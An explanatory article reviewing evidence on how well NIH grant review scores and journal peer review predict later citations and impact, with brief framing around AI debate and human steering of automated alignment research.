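# How well expert peer review predicts the impact of research

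## What reviewers are asked to predict, and how their predictions are checked

Peer review is the judgment of a research proposal or paper by researchers who work in the same field or a nearby one. Funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) use it to choose which projects to pay for, and journals and conferences use it to choose which papers to publish. Part of a grant reviewer's job is to predict how much the proposed work will matter. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) covers 48 studies that compared grant reviewers' decisions with an outside measure of the applicants or their research. Most of the studies found that the decisions had some predictive power, but many of the effects were small. Several suggested that reviewers can tell poor proposals from good ones but have trouble telling good ones from the best.

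How well experts predict the impact of research also matters for AI safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a leading plan for making very capable AI safe, in which AI agents take over a growing share of the safety research. Late in such a programme, the agents would propose research directions while people steered the work and allocated resources, much as a funding body does, in the paper's comparison. Bowkis and colleagues also class steering research among the tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Experts who read a full proposal predict its impact only modestly well, which raises the question of how far a human judge can be trusted to settle an argument between AI systems about which research to do.

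Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed AI debate, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent recommends a holiday in Bali, its opponent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the point where the argument stops, not survey every consideration. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. Debate is usually compared with consultancy,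 in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes this comparison. When the question is which research to pursue, the point where the argument stops may be a forecast about work not yet done, the kind of forecast grant reviewers have made for decades.

### One proposal at the NIH

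A proposal to the NIH goes to a panel of scientists called a study section. At least three members read it closely, write critiques and give it preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). If three reviewers give scores of 2, 3 and 4, the average is 3.0.

After triage, the panel normally discusses only the half of its proposals with the better preliminary averages. A lapse in federal funding in October 2025 left NIH with a backlog, and its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) keeps the share discussed to 30–35% in most meetings. The middle third now goes forward without discussion but remains eligible for funding.

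Suppose an application's score of 3.0 is good enough for it to be discussed. NIH's *Reviewer Guide* gives the first assigned reviewer three or four minutes to explain the score and the other two at most three minutes each. They address whether the work should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the people and equipment are in place. The remaining members then ask questions and offer their own views. The stated goal of the discussion is "clarity, not consensus". At the end, the assigned reviewers announce their final scores, which set a range. A member may score outside that range but has to give a reason.

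Suppose the reviewer who began at 4 has moved to 3, so the reviewers' scores now range from 2 to 3. Every eligible member then privately marks a whole number, as described in an archived NIH guide, *Scoring & Summary Statements*. If eight of twenty members give a 2, ten give a 3 and two dissenters give a 4, the average is 2.7. NIH multiplies the average by ten and reports a score of 27.

Some panels score more generously than others, so a raw score of 27 means little outside the panel that gave it. The NIH therefore also gives many proposals a percentile. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from its neurology institute (NINDS), explains that the percentile ranks a proposal against the others that the panel reviewed at its last three meetings. As with raw scores, a lower percentile is better. If the panel reviewed 200 proposals over those meetings and 30 of them, including this one,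 scored 27 or better, the proposal is at the 15th percentile.

The chance of funding for an application at the 15th percentile depends on the year. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, analysed 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008 for the R01, the NIH's standard project grant. The NIH funded 95–96% of applications in the best tenth, 86% of those between the 10th and 15th percentiles, 57% of those in the next five points and about one in thirty of those between the 35th and 40th percentiles. About 15% of the awards went to proposals that would not have been funded in strict score order. By the 2025 fiscal year, the cutoff was much stricter. According to DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a blog post by a pseudonymous NIH reviewer, the overall success rate was about 13%, and the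 agency funded virtually all applications only down to the 4th percentile.

About half of the NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a percentile beyond which they normally did not fund proposals. The NIH ended that practice from January 2026 (NIH, 2025), and staff now weigh scores together with the written critiques, health priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of grants. In August 2026 the agency proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles. Applicants and staff would see only whether a discussed proposal fell in the top quarter or the second quarter, so a proposal at the 15th percentile would look the same as one at the 1st. One reason the NIH gave was that scores discriminate imperfectly between proposals.

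Journal and conference reviewers have less to predict than grant reviewers, because they can already see the results. They judge whether the results are right and how other researchers will receive them. A journal editor typically sends a manuscript to two or three reviewers, who recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. The paper may go through several rounds, and if it is rejected, the author can submit it to another journal. Large computer science conferences handle thousands of papers in one batch against a fixed deadline. Reviewers give numerical scores, authors can often respond briefly in writing, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision.

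### Measuring the quality of a forecast

Predictive validity is how strongly a score given in advance is related to the outcome it is meant to predict. Studies usually express it as a correlation, r, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. (Lower NIH scores are better, so a useful score correlates negatively with success, and the size of r matters here, not the minus sign.) With r = 0.3, the score accounts for 9% of the variation in outcomes, since 0.3 squared is 0.09. That is a small share, but a funder mostly has to choose between proposals, and the score looks a little more useful for that. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, the better-scored of two proposals turns out better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is 60% for r = 0.3 and 67% for r = 0.5, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation shrinks when outcomes are known only for proposals that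 had already scored well, an effect called restriction of range.

When an outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether a paper became one of the most cited in its field, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that reviewers' scores rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For example, four successes and five failures make twenty possible pairs. If the success has the better score in thirteen of them, the AUC is 13/20, or 0.65. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

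Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. It is usually measured by the intraclass correlation, which can be calculated from the scores without any data on outcomes. If single reviewers' scores have a variance of 1.0 and real differences between proposals contribute 0.3 of it, the reliability is 0.3. Averaging the scores of several reviewers raises reliability. For k independent reviewers with individual reliability ρ, the reliability of their average is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so the average of three reviewers with a reliability of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.56.

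A score's reliability limits how well it can predict impact, because its correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Here that limit is 0.55 for one reviewer and 0.75 for three. High reliability does not guarantee good predictions, though. Reviewers who all scored proposals by the fame of the applicant's university would agree almost perfectly and might still predict impact poorly.

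That last case is an example of systematic error, which judges share. Random error differs from judge to judge or from day to day. Suppose a proposal deserves a 3 and each reviewer's score is off by about one point in a random direction. The average of four reviewers will typically be off by half a point and the average of sixteen by a quarter, because random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of judges. Now suppose that all sixteen also mark the proposal one point too harshly because its method is unfamiliar. Their average will be near 4, and adding reviewers from the same field will not correct it. Agreement between reviewers cannot reveal this error, because they all make it. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in bodies of evidence, where ten papers with the same conclusion look like strong support until someone notices that they all depend on one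 untested assumption.

### Citations as the outcome

Studies usually check reviewers' predictions against citations, the number of times later papers refer to the work. Citation counts are public, cover most of science and cost little to collect, and universities have used them for decades in hiring and promotion. Of the 48 studies that Gallo and Glisson reviewed, 69% used publication or citation measures. About half used other measures, such as patents or a second peer review after the project ended, but only a quarter used more than one measure.

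A hundred citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another, and older papers have had more time to be cited. Researchers therefore usually compare a paper's citation count with those of other papers from the same field and year.

Citation counts remain skewed after any such adjustment. Among roughly 137,000 NIH project grants funded between 1980 and 2008, the papers from the median grant had drawn 116 citations by 2013. The mean was 291, pulled up by a small number of grants, and the standard deviation was 574. A panel could therefore rank nearly all its proposals sensibly but score poorly on total citations because it missed the one that produced a landmark paper, or score very well because of one lucky pick. Analysts try to limit the problem by using logarithms or ranks, or by asking only whether a paper was among the top 1% or 5% of its year.

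Researchers also dispute whether citations measure the right thing. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, in *Citations, Citation Indicators, and Research Quality*, accept that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but find no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. Practical use is particularly hard to trace, because a new treatment draws on a large body of work and it is seldom possible to say how much any one paper contributed. The value of work that spares others a dead end is even harder to trace. A careful experiment showing that a promising drug target does nothing may save several laboratories years of effort, yet journals may not take it, and a result that appears only in a conference talk or a blog post may earn no citations in the standard databases. *Citations* (2016), an article on the "impact fallacy", finds short-term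 citations a doubtful guide to quality because it treats them as a currency at the research front, where many claims prove transitory.

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH's own Center for Scientific Review, make this argument most strongly. They argue that scientists choose what to cite largely to persuade readers, so studies with strong, statistically significant results collect many more citations than equally relevant studies with small or null effects. Small samples and analyses chosen after seeing the data also easily produce large effects, so the most striking results are often exaggerated or wrong. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have failed to hold up. A reviewer who gives a low score to a striking but underpowered study may therefore be right about the science and still be counted as wrong when citations are the measure. They conclude that nobody had yet run a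 proper test of NIH review, which would fund proposals at random across the whole range of scores, carry them out unchanged and judge the results on validity as well as impact.

The two had an institutional interest in shielding their agency's reviewers from an unflattering measure, but their argument is sound regardless of who makes it. If striking claims attract more citations than sound ones, a strong correlation between scores and citations is suspect too, because reviewers may share the taste of the scientists who later do the citing. Traag (2025), in a review of research on citations, notes that nobody can observe research quality. Scores and citations are therefore both imperfect indicators, and when they disagree, the comparison alone cannot show which is wrong.

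Reviewers may also have been judging something other than future citations. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, in force since January 2025, they assess how likely a project is to exert a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field, considering the importance of the work, its rigour and feasibility, and whether the team has the skills and resources it needs. The criteria do not mention citations. Suppose a score gives equal weight to importance and feasibility, the two vary independently and by the same amount, and only importance is related to citations. If reviewers' judgments of importance correlated with citations at 0.5, their overall scores would correlate at only 0.35 (0.5 divided by the square root of two). The drop at the NIH is probably smaller, because a project that cannot be done yields few papers to cite, and the agency tells its reviewers to let importance drive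 the score. The drop would be larger at a journal that asks reviewers only whether a paper's methods are sound.

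## Scores of funded grants and what the grants produced

Researchers usually test a grant panel by comparing the scores it gave to funded proposals with what the grants had produced some years later. They leave out rejected proposals because projects that never ran produced no papers to count.

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest study of this kind in 2015. It covers 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, of which 56% supported new projects and the rest renewed existing ones. The average grant had a percentile score of 14.2, with a standard deviation of 10.17 points. Li and Agha linked each grant to the papers that acknowledged it within five years (an average of 7.4 papers per grant), to the citations those papers had received by 2013, and to patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers.

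### A small advantage for better scores

Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, produced 14.6% fewer papers and 18.6% fewer citations. This gap could arise without any insight from reviewers, since some panels cover fields where everyone publishes and cites more. A reviewer who looked only at the applicant's list of publications would also tend to pick people who go on to publish well.

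Li and Agha therefore added controls in stages to see how much of the gap would remain. In their model, expected citations equal exp(βs + controls), where s is the percentile score, so each extra point changes expected citations by the same percentage. With all the controls included, β was −0.0158. A grant scored one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse was then expected to receive exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) = 0.85 times as many citations, or about 15% fewer.

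| Controls | Change in citations for a score one standard deviation worse | Change in papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18.6% | −14.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | −19.6% | −8.8% |
| The above, plus the applicant's recent papers and their citations | −15.2% | −7.4% |
| The above, plus degree, experience, earlier NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −14.8% | −7.3% |

The applicant's publication record accounts for about a quarter of the citation gap between grants from the same panel and year. Experience, earlier grants and the university's standing account for almost none of the rest. Reviewers may have drawn on things that publication counts miss, such as which laboratories are well run. Reputation alone is an unlikely explanation, because the relation between scores and citations was just as strong among applicants who had had little time to build a reputation. A score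 one percentile point worse went with 1.5% fewer citations for applicants within ten years of their last degree and 1.4% fewer for more senior applicants.

The relation was stronger for the most cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% of their year by citations, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%, and with 14% fewer patents. These figures are evidence against the idea that panels give worse scores to the work most likely to be influential, a concern related to some scientists' argument that tight budgets push panels towards safe projects.

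Most of the advantage was at the very top of the scale. Grants with percentiles near zero produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than similar grants near the 10th percentile. That is one extra landmark paper for every twenty grants, which equals the average per grant across the whole sample. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy interprets the result as a doubling of the chance of a landmark paper and finds it underwhelming. Clancy suggests that if reviewers were really accurate, a top-scored proposal might be ten times as likely as an average one to produce such a paper.

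Among the funded grants that Li and Agha studied, those with better scores produced slightly more papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking, and scores had no visible relation to the number in the bottom fifth. The panels had already removed most of the weak proposals, so they may have been good at spotting them even though the scores of funded grants don't show it. These results therefore may not conflict with the wider pattern that Gallo and Glisson found, in which reviewers had trouble mainly at the top.

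About 1% of the grants had percentiles worse than 50. Among these, the relation reversed, and worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff had picked these proposals from a very large number with similar scores, so their success may reflect the staff's judgment. It is weak evidence of how a typical proposal at the 60th percentile would have fared.

### Two verdicts on the same grants

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the same data and reached a much less favorable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded proposals with worse scores. Each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, but the score accounted for only 0.78% of the variation in citations between grants. A random forest, a statistical method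 that can also capture nonlinear relations, raised the figure to 0.98%.

The AUC for telling the more-cited half of the grants from the less-cited half was 0.54. The average percentile was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the less-cited half. Even among the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could save effort by identifying the best 20% of proposals and leaving the choice among them to a lottery or to the funder's priorities.

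Both analyses describe the data correctly. The full sample averages 291 citations per grant, so 15% fewer is a loss of about 43. That is 0.075 of the standard deviation of 574, and squaring that figure implies that scores explain about 0.6% of the variation in citations. Li and Agha's straight-line fit without controls has a slope of 5.3 citations per point, or 54 for one standard deviation of score. This implies a correlation of about 0.095, so scores explain about 0.9% of the variation, very close to what Fang and colleagues found.

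The value of such an edge depends on how many grants the funder chooses. If two portfolios of 1,000 grants differ in score by one standard deviation, the better-scored one should average 43 more citations per grant. Luck would typically shift that difference by about 26, so the better-scored portfolio would come out ahead roughly 95% of the time. When a funder chooses between two individual grants, the expected advantage is the same, but the effect of luck is much larger.

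Clancy's best guess is instead that the studies disagree because Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, in which a few extremely highly cited grants account for much of the variation. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's approach, which uses percentage changes. This difference may affect the share of variation explained, but it cannot explain the poor AUC, which depends only on whether a grant was above or below the median.

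Fang and colleagues also suspected that even the weak correlation they found between scores and citations was partly spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while grants needed increasingly better scores to be funded, so later grants would tend to have both better scores and more citations. They could not adjust for the year of the award. Li and Agha compared grants within the same panel and year, and found that this made the relation between scores and citations slightly stronger.

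Fang and colleagues concluded that most applications with percentiles from 3 to 20 were indistinguishable, which goes further than their data allow. They found that grants with percentiles of 2 or better drew significantly more citations than the rest, but saw no significant differences between neighbouring scores from 3 to 20. Each percentile point contained about 5,000 grants on average, but citations varied so much between grants that chance alone would typically separate two neighbouring averages by about 12 citations, more than the 9.6 expected from the trend. The comparison could therefore easily miss a steady decline from the 3rd to the 20th percentile.

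### Smaller studies and different measures of success

NIH institutes had already tested their own grants. Danthi and colleagues reported in 2014 that the percentiles of 1,492 grants from the heart, lung and blood institute did not correlate with papers or citations. *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity* (Doyle, Quinn and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,755 new grants from the mental health institute and also found no correlation. Gallo and Glisson point out that both studies measured output per dollar.

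A larger study from the heart institute, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), followed 6,873 new cardiovascular grants awarded between 1980 and 2011, which led to 62,468 articles. Of these articles, 22% were among the top 10% by citations for their topic, type and year. Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more of these top articles, but the percentiles predicted them little better than chance (AUC 0.52). Grants with better percentiles also had larger budgets, and the association disappeared when the analysts counted top articles per million dollars.

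Funders have good reason to care about output per dollar, but it is a harsh test of reviewers because it assumes that twice the money should produce twice the papers. If extra money brings diminishing returns, as several studies suggest, a large grant will look inefficient however good its idea was. Better-scored grants at the heart institute were larger, so dividing by the budget puts them at a disadvantage. Li and Agha instead controlled for award size, which meant estimating the effect of money from the data, and their estimate for citations did not change.

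Jeremy Berg, who directed the NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), looked at total output instead. He analysed 789 grants from the 2006 fiscal year in two blog posts, the second titled *Productivity Metrics and Peer Review Scores, Continued* (2011). By April 2011, these grants had produced 6,554 papers, which had been cited 79,295 times. Berg ranked the grants from best score to worst and calculated a running total of their citations. If scores were unrelated to citations, the best-scored tenth of grants would have about a tenth of the citations, and the best half about half.

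The actual curve rose a little faster than that. Its Gini coefficient, which measures departure from an even spread, was 0.096, or 3.5 standard deviations above what random ordering would give. On a smooth curve, a coefficient of 0.096 would mean that the better-scored half of the grants received about 57% of the citations. Highly cited papers, however, were spread fairly evenly across the scores. This conflicts with Li and Agha's result for top papers, but Berg had far fewer grants, and the advantage Li and Agha found came mostly from grants in the very best percentiles.

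Berg also compared new projects with renewals. For new projects, output hardly changed with the score and rose slightly beyond the 12th percentile. For renewals, it fell more steadily as scores got worse. Li and Agha found a smaller difference in the same direction, with each one-point worsening in score associated with 1.3% fewer citations for new grants and 1.8% fewer for renewals. Reviewers of a renewal can see what the project has already produced, so they are partly predicting that a successful project will continue to succeed. The weaker relationship for new grants is therefore a better guide to how well reviewers can judge an untried idea.

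In an essay two years later, Berg called the level of prediction "modest" but counted it among the first direct evidence that panels can identify the more productive applications. There was no noticeable drop in productivity even near the 20th percentile. Fang and colleagues cite another Berg article, on more than 400 renewals at the same institute, as finding no correlation. That is hard to reconcile with the blog posts, where renewals showed the clearer trend.

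Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied a biomedical funder outside the NIH that they could not name. It received 2,063 applications between 1999 and 2006 and funded 227. The programme recruited mostly new reviewers each year and treated every application as new, so no score reflected an applicant's second attempt. Gallo and colleagues adjusted each grant's citations for the age of its papers and reported an R² of 0.44 between scores and citations, far higher than in any NIH study.

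That figure is based on averages, because Gallo and colleagues grouped grants with identical scores into 21 sets and compared the average citations of each set. Averaging removes much of the luck that makes individual projects hard to predict. Their simpler comparison, of grants scored 1.7 or better with the rest (on a scale from 1 to 5), gives a fairer idea of how well scores predict the results of individual grants. The difference was statistically significant, but judging from the test result, it accounted for only about 3% of the variation between grants.

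They also left out one exceptionally cited grant, which had an excellent score of 1.3, because they feared it would create a false trend. That is understandable in a sample of 227, but exceptional grants produce much of what a funder gets for its money. In this programme, 30% of the grants produced 89% of the citation impact.

A third of the grants produced no papers at all. When Gallo and Glisson re-examined the data, they found that grants with worse scores were more likely to produce none, although the trend was not quite statistically significant. Unproductive grants had a median score of 1.9 and productive ones 1.7. This is weak evidence that the reviewers could predict failure, not only success.

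A real but very small correlation would explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies. If the correlation is 0.09, a study of 227 grants would detect it about 25% of the time, a study of 789 about 70% of the time, and a study of 1,492 more than 90% of the time. These figures are rough because citation counts are so skewed. The first heart institute study had 1,492 grants, so it probably missed the correlation because it used a per-dollar measure, not because its sample was too small.

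Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reviewed 105 papers and concluded that grant peer review is "at best, a weak predictor" of future performance. They listed six studies that found no association between rankings and later publications or citations, and two that found a weak one. Counting studies this way gives a null result from a small sample as much weight as a clear trend in a huge one, but "weak" also fairly describes the results from large samples. They also mention a test that did not rely on citations, in which reviewers' opinions only weakly predicted the commercial success of early technologies at small companies.

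More recent work has not changed these conclusions much. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, calls the evidence on panel scores mixed and relies largely on the same studies from 2014 and 2015. Wang also points out a weakness in all of these studies, which have scores for every application but outcomes only for the funded ones.

### Correcting for the missing proposals

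Restriction of range can make a good selection method look poor. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate this with a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for choosing trainee pilots. Among all applicants, the correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64. Among the 13% with the best scores, it was only 0.18, because their scores differed little while everything else that affects success, such as health and luck, varied as much as before.

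Statisticians have a standard correction for restriction of range. It assumes that the same straight line links scores to outcomes across the whole range, and that outcomes scatter around the line by the same amount everywhere. If r is the correlation among the selected cases and u is the standard deviation of all the scores divided by that of the selected ones, the correlation for everyone is

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

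The numerator increases the correlation to match the wider range of scores. The denominator adjusts for the greater variation in outcomes when the weaker cases are included.

In Fang and colleagues' data, r is the square root of 0.0078, or 0.088. The grants' scores have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. Percentiles for all applications run evenly from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of 28.9, so u is about 5.2. The formula then raises the correlation from 0.088 to 0.42. By the bell-curve rule, a reviewer choosing between two random applications would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 53% for two that both scored in the top fifth.

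The correction is too large because it assumes a linear relation that cannot hold across the full range of scores. The typical grant in this group had a percentile just under 10 and drew roughly 300 citations. If each further percentile point lowers expected citations by 9.6, they reach zero near the 40th percentile and about minus 280 at the 70th. The real relation has to flatten somewhere, so weak proposals must differ less from strong ones in expected citations than the formula assumes.

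The relationship between scores and citations already flattens among the funded grants. Li and Agha's full sample includes the grants with percentiles worse than 20, and its scores have a standard deviation of 10.17. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.16 for this smaller extension of the range, but the actual correlation is the 0.095 calculated above, barely higher than in the top fifth alone. The slope drops from 9.6 citations per point in the top fifth to 5.3 in the full sample.

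A curve like the one in Li and Agha's model is more realistic. Without controls, each one-point worsening in percentile score lowers expected citations by about 2%, so they keep falling but never reach zero. If that pattern held across all percentiles, the correlation for the whole pool of applications would be about 0.15, assuming that weak proposals vary as much around the curve as funded ones. It would be nearer 0.25 if the variation shrinks along with expected citations. These figures are guesses about projects that never ran, and the true correlation could be higher if many rejected proposals had flaws that would have made them fail.

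The correlation for all applications describes how well a panel can sort proposals of mixed quality. The uncorrected 0.09 is the relevant figure for a funder that can pay for only one proposal in ten, because such a funder spends most of its effort choosing among strong proposals. Gallo and Glisson mention a competition in which second-round scores had no correlation with later citations. The first round had already removed the weaker proposals, which left little difference in quality for the second panel to detect.

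### Awards out of order and projects that changed

Besides restriction of range, Lindner and Nakamura object that the funded proposals with poor scores in studies of this kind are not typical of proposals with those scores. Staff chose them by reading the applications and critiques and picking the ones they thought stood out. Between the 25th and 30th percentiles, they funded one application in six. About 15% of all awards were made out of score order, ranging from 3% at the institute on aging to 42% at the centre for complementary medicine.

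If the staff chose well, the weakly scored grants in these studies are much better than the hundreds of similarly scored proposals the staff did not fund. Scores would then look less informative than they are, which may explain part of the flattening beyond the 20th percentile. Li and Agha considered this problem but took such exceptions to be rare, at under 3% of cases. Lindner and Nakamura's figure is much higher, and Fang and colleagues cite a government audit that found that 13% of R01 awards from 2003 to 2007 were exceptions.

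Li and Agha ran a check that does not depend on how common the exceptions were. They repeated the analysis using only grants with percentiles of 15 or better, a range in which the NIH funded almost 93% of applications and staff had little room to choose. Each one-point worsening in percentile was associated with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% in the full sample. Either the staff's choices had hidden part of the relation, or scores are more informative near the top, or both.

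Lindner and Nakamura finally object that the NIH often funded a different project from the one the panel had scored. Before making an award, staff could negotiate with the applicant to fix a weak design or drop an unnecessary experiment, but the score stayed the same. The records show signs of these changes. Awarded budgets were smaller and projects shorter than applicants had requested, and both cuts were deeper for proposals with worse scores. Applicants with worse scores also waited longer for their money.

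It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A project that staff have helped to repair should do better than its score suggests, which would weaken the relation between scores and outcomes. A smaller and shorter grant should produce fewer papers whatever the quality of the idea, which would strengthen the relation. Li and Agha control for the size of the award, which removes some of the bias from smaller grants, but nobody has measured the effect of staff help. Better evidence has to come from proposals that fell below the funding line and went ahead anyway, as some did when the NIH received stimulus money in 2009.

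## Following work that was rejected or nearly rejected

By following rejected work, researchers can compare review scores with outcomes over a much wider range of scores than they can by studying only funded grants, without using a formula to estimate missing outcomes. Papers suit this approach better than grants because a rejected paper already exists and its authors can submit it elsewhere.

Rejection also changes what happens to a paper. If a famous journal doubled the citations of everything it printed, its papers would collect twice as many citations as the ones it turned away, even if the editor had chosen them at random. Revision can have the opposite effect and make a sound rejection look like a mistake. Authors may use the reviews to repair a rejected paper before submitting it again, so that other scientists cite a better version than the one the reviewers read. *Assessing peer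 review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* gives such repairs as one reason to trace rejected papers.

Some rejected papers also can't be found in another journal. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine*, a study of one medical journal, found that only 485 of 983 rejected manuscripts had been published elsewhere, 91% of them in journals with a lower impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article). Researchers have to count the missing half as failures or leave them out, and the choice can change the result considerably.

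### Grants that the 2009 stimulus paid for

In 2009 the US Congress gave the NIH $10.4 billion as part of an economic stimulus package, with two years to spend it. The agency spent about $1.7 billion on proposals that its panels had already reviewed and rated worthwhile but that it could not otherwise afford. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 projects that the NIH funded from its regular budget under the same calls for proposals.

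The regular projects did somewhat better. A stimulus project's most cited paper had about 10% fewer citations than the most cited paper from a regular project under the same call. Among projects that published anything, 7% of the regular ones and 4% of the stimulus ones produced a paper in the top 5% of the sample by citations. When Park and colleagues compared projects within the same call, stimulus projects were no more likely than regular ones to produce nothing. Stimulus projects tended to start later, which gave them less time to publish, but this does not explain the gap. Among projects that began between May and September 2009, regular ones had 14–19% more citations.

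When Park and colleagues adjusted citations for cost, the gap came mainly from R01 grants. They found little difference for smaller grants meant for exploratory work. They could not tell whether this was because early ideas are harder to judge or because the NIH does not choose such grants strictly on expected quality.

Most of the difference between stimulus and regular projects disappeared when the researchers controlled for features such as the applicants' recent grants, the institution's record and team size. They took this as a hint that the NIH may have little insight beyond such visible features. That reading is doubtful, because they counted team members from the author lists of the papers each project produced. A project with more papers will almost automatically have more authors, so controlling for team size removes part of the difference the study set out to measure.

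The study also provides little evidence about proposals close to the funding line. Park and colleagues had no scores, so they had to compare everything above the line with a batch from below it. As Clancy points out, the group above the line included the proposals reviewers liked best, and Li and Agha had found that scores were most informative among those.

In 2015, Danthi and colleagues compared grants closer to the funding line: 165 R01 grants that missed the payline of the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute but were funded with stimulus money, and 458 that met it. The stimulus grants were shorter and smaller, and their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the others, according to Wang. Counting impact per dollar favours small grants, as it did in the institute's earlier studies. The sample was also too small to settle the matter. Li and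 Agha's results imply a gap of about 0.075 standard deviations for ten percentile points of score, which a comparison of this size would detect only about one time in eight.

### Papers that journals turned down

Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, followed all 507 research papers submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* over one year from mid-2004. The journal accepted 128 and rejected 331, 128 of them without outside review. The other 48 were withdrawn or not resubmitted. Jackson and colleagues found 243 of the rejected papers in 84 other journals. They counted each paper's citations over the three years after publication and divided by the average for the whole group, so a paper with a value of 1.0 was cited as often as the average submission. Unpublished papers counted as zero.

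Papers that the editors rejected without review averaged 0.60, those rejected after review 0.87 and those accepted 1.56. These averages count unpublished papers as zero, which widens the gap between accepted and rejected papers. Rejected papers that were published elsewhere averaged 1.1, so accepted papers had about 40% more citations than these. Some of that lead may come from the journal's own readership, but readership cannot explain the difference between the two rejected groups, because the journal published neither. The editors could apparently tell weak papers from middling ones at a first reading, if failing to get published is a sign of weakness.

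Jackson and colleagues counted an outcome as correct if the journal accepted a paper that went on to have above-average citations, or did not accept one that did not. By that measure, 71% of the outcomes were correct. But only 165 of the 507 submissions ended up above average, so an editor who rejected everything would have been right 67% of the time, and one who accepted 128 papers at random would have been right about 59% of the time. The journal accepted 44% of the above-average papers and 16% of the others, so it had some ability to tell them apart, but it missed more than half of the better-cited papers.

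The reviewers' ratings were less predictive than the editors' decisions. Their average quality rating had an AUC of 0.59 for telling above-average papers from the rest. Higher ratings for originality made acceptance more likely but had almost no relation to citations. Clarity of writing had the strongest relation to citations but made no independent difference to acceptance. This mismatch may reflect how scientists choose what to cite as much as how reviewers judge papers, since scientists may prefer to cite papers they can follow easily.

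Jackson and colleagues also found that the journal sorted 69% of papers correctly when it had three reviewers but only 35% when it had two. A third reviewer alone is unlikely to have made that much difference. Accepting papers at random would have sorted well over 35% of all the submissions correctly, so the papers with two reviewers probably differed from the rest in other ways.

Siler, Lee and Bero examined more selective journals, following manuscripts submitted to *The Lancet*, *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The BMJ* in 2003 and 2004. They compared the accepted manuscripts with rejected ones that eventually appeared elsewhere (The BMJ, 2014). The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were published. Siler and colleagues still concluded that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions.

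Editors had rejected 12 of those 14 papers without sending them out for review, so outside reviewers had a chance to recognise only two. The journals also accepted so few papers that they could have missed all 14 by chance. A random selection of 40 of the 808 papers would miss all 14 about half the time, and a random selection of 60 would miss them about a third of the time. The results give no evidence that the journals could identify the most cited papers, but they do not show that the journals did worse than chance.

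Siler and colleagues also had reviewers' scores for some of the papers. Clancy reports that among 89 papers that the journals rejected after review, those with better initial scores were later cited more, though the correlation was weak. Among 40 that they accepted after review, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from noise. The rejected papers that became highly cited were all published in another journal within 500 days.

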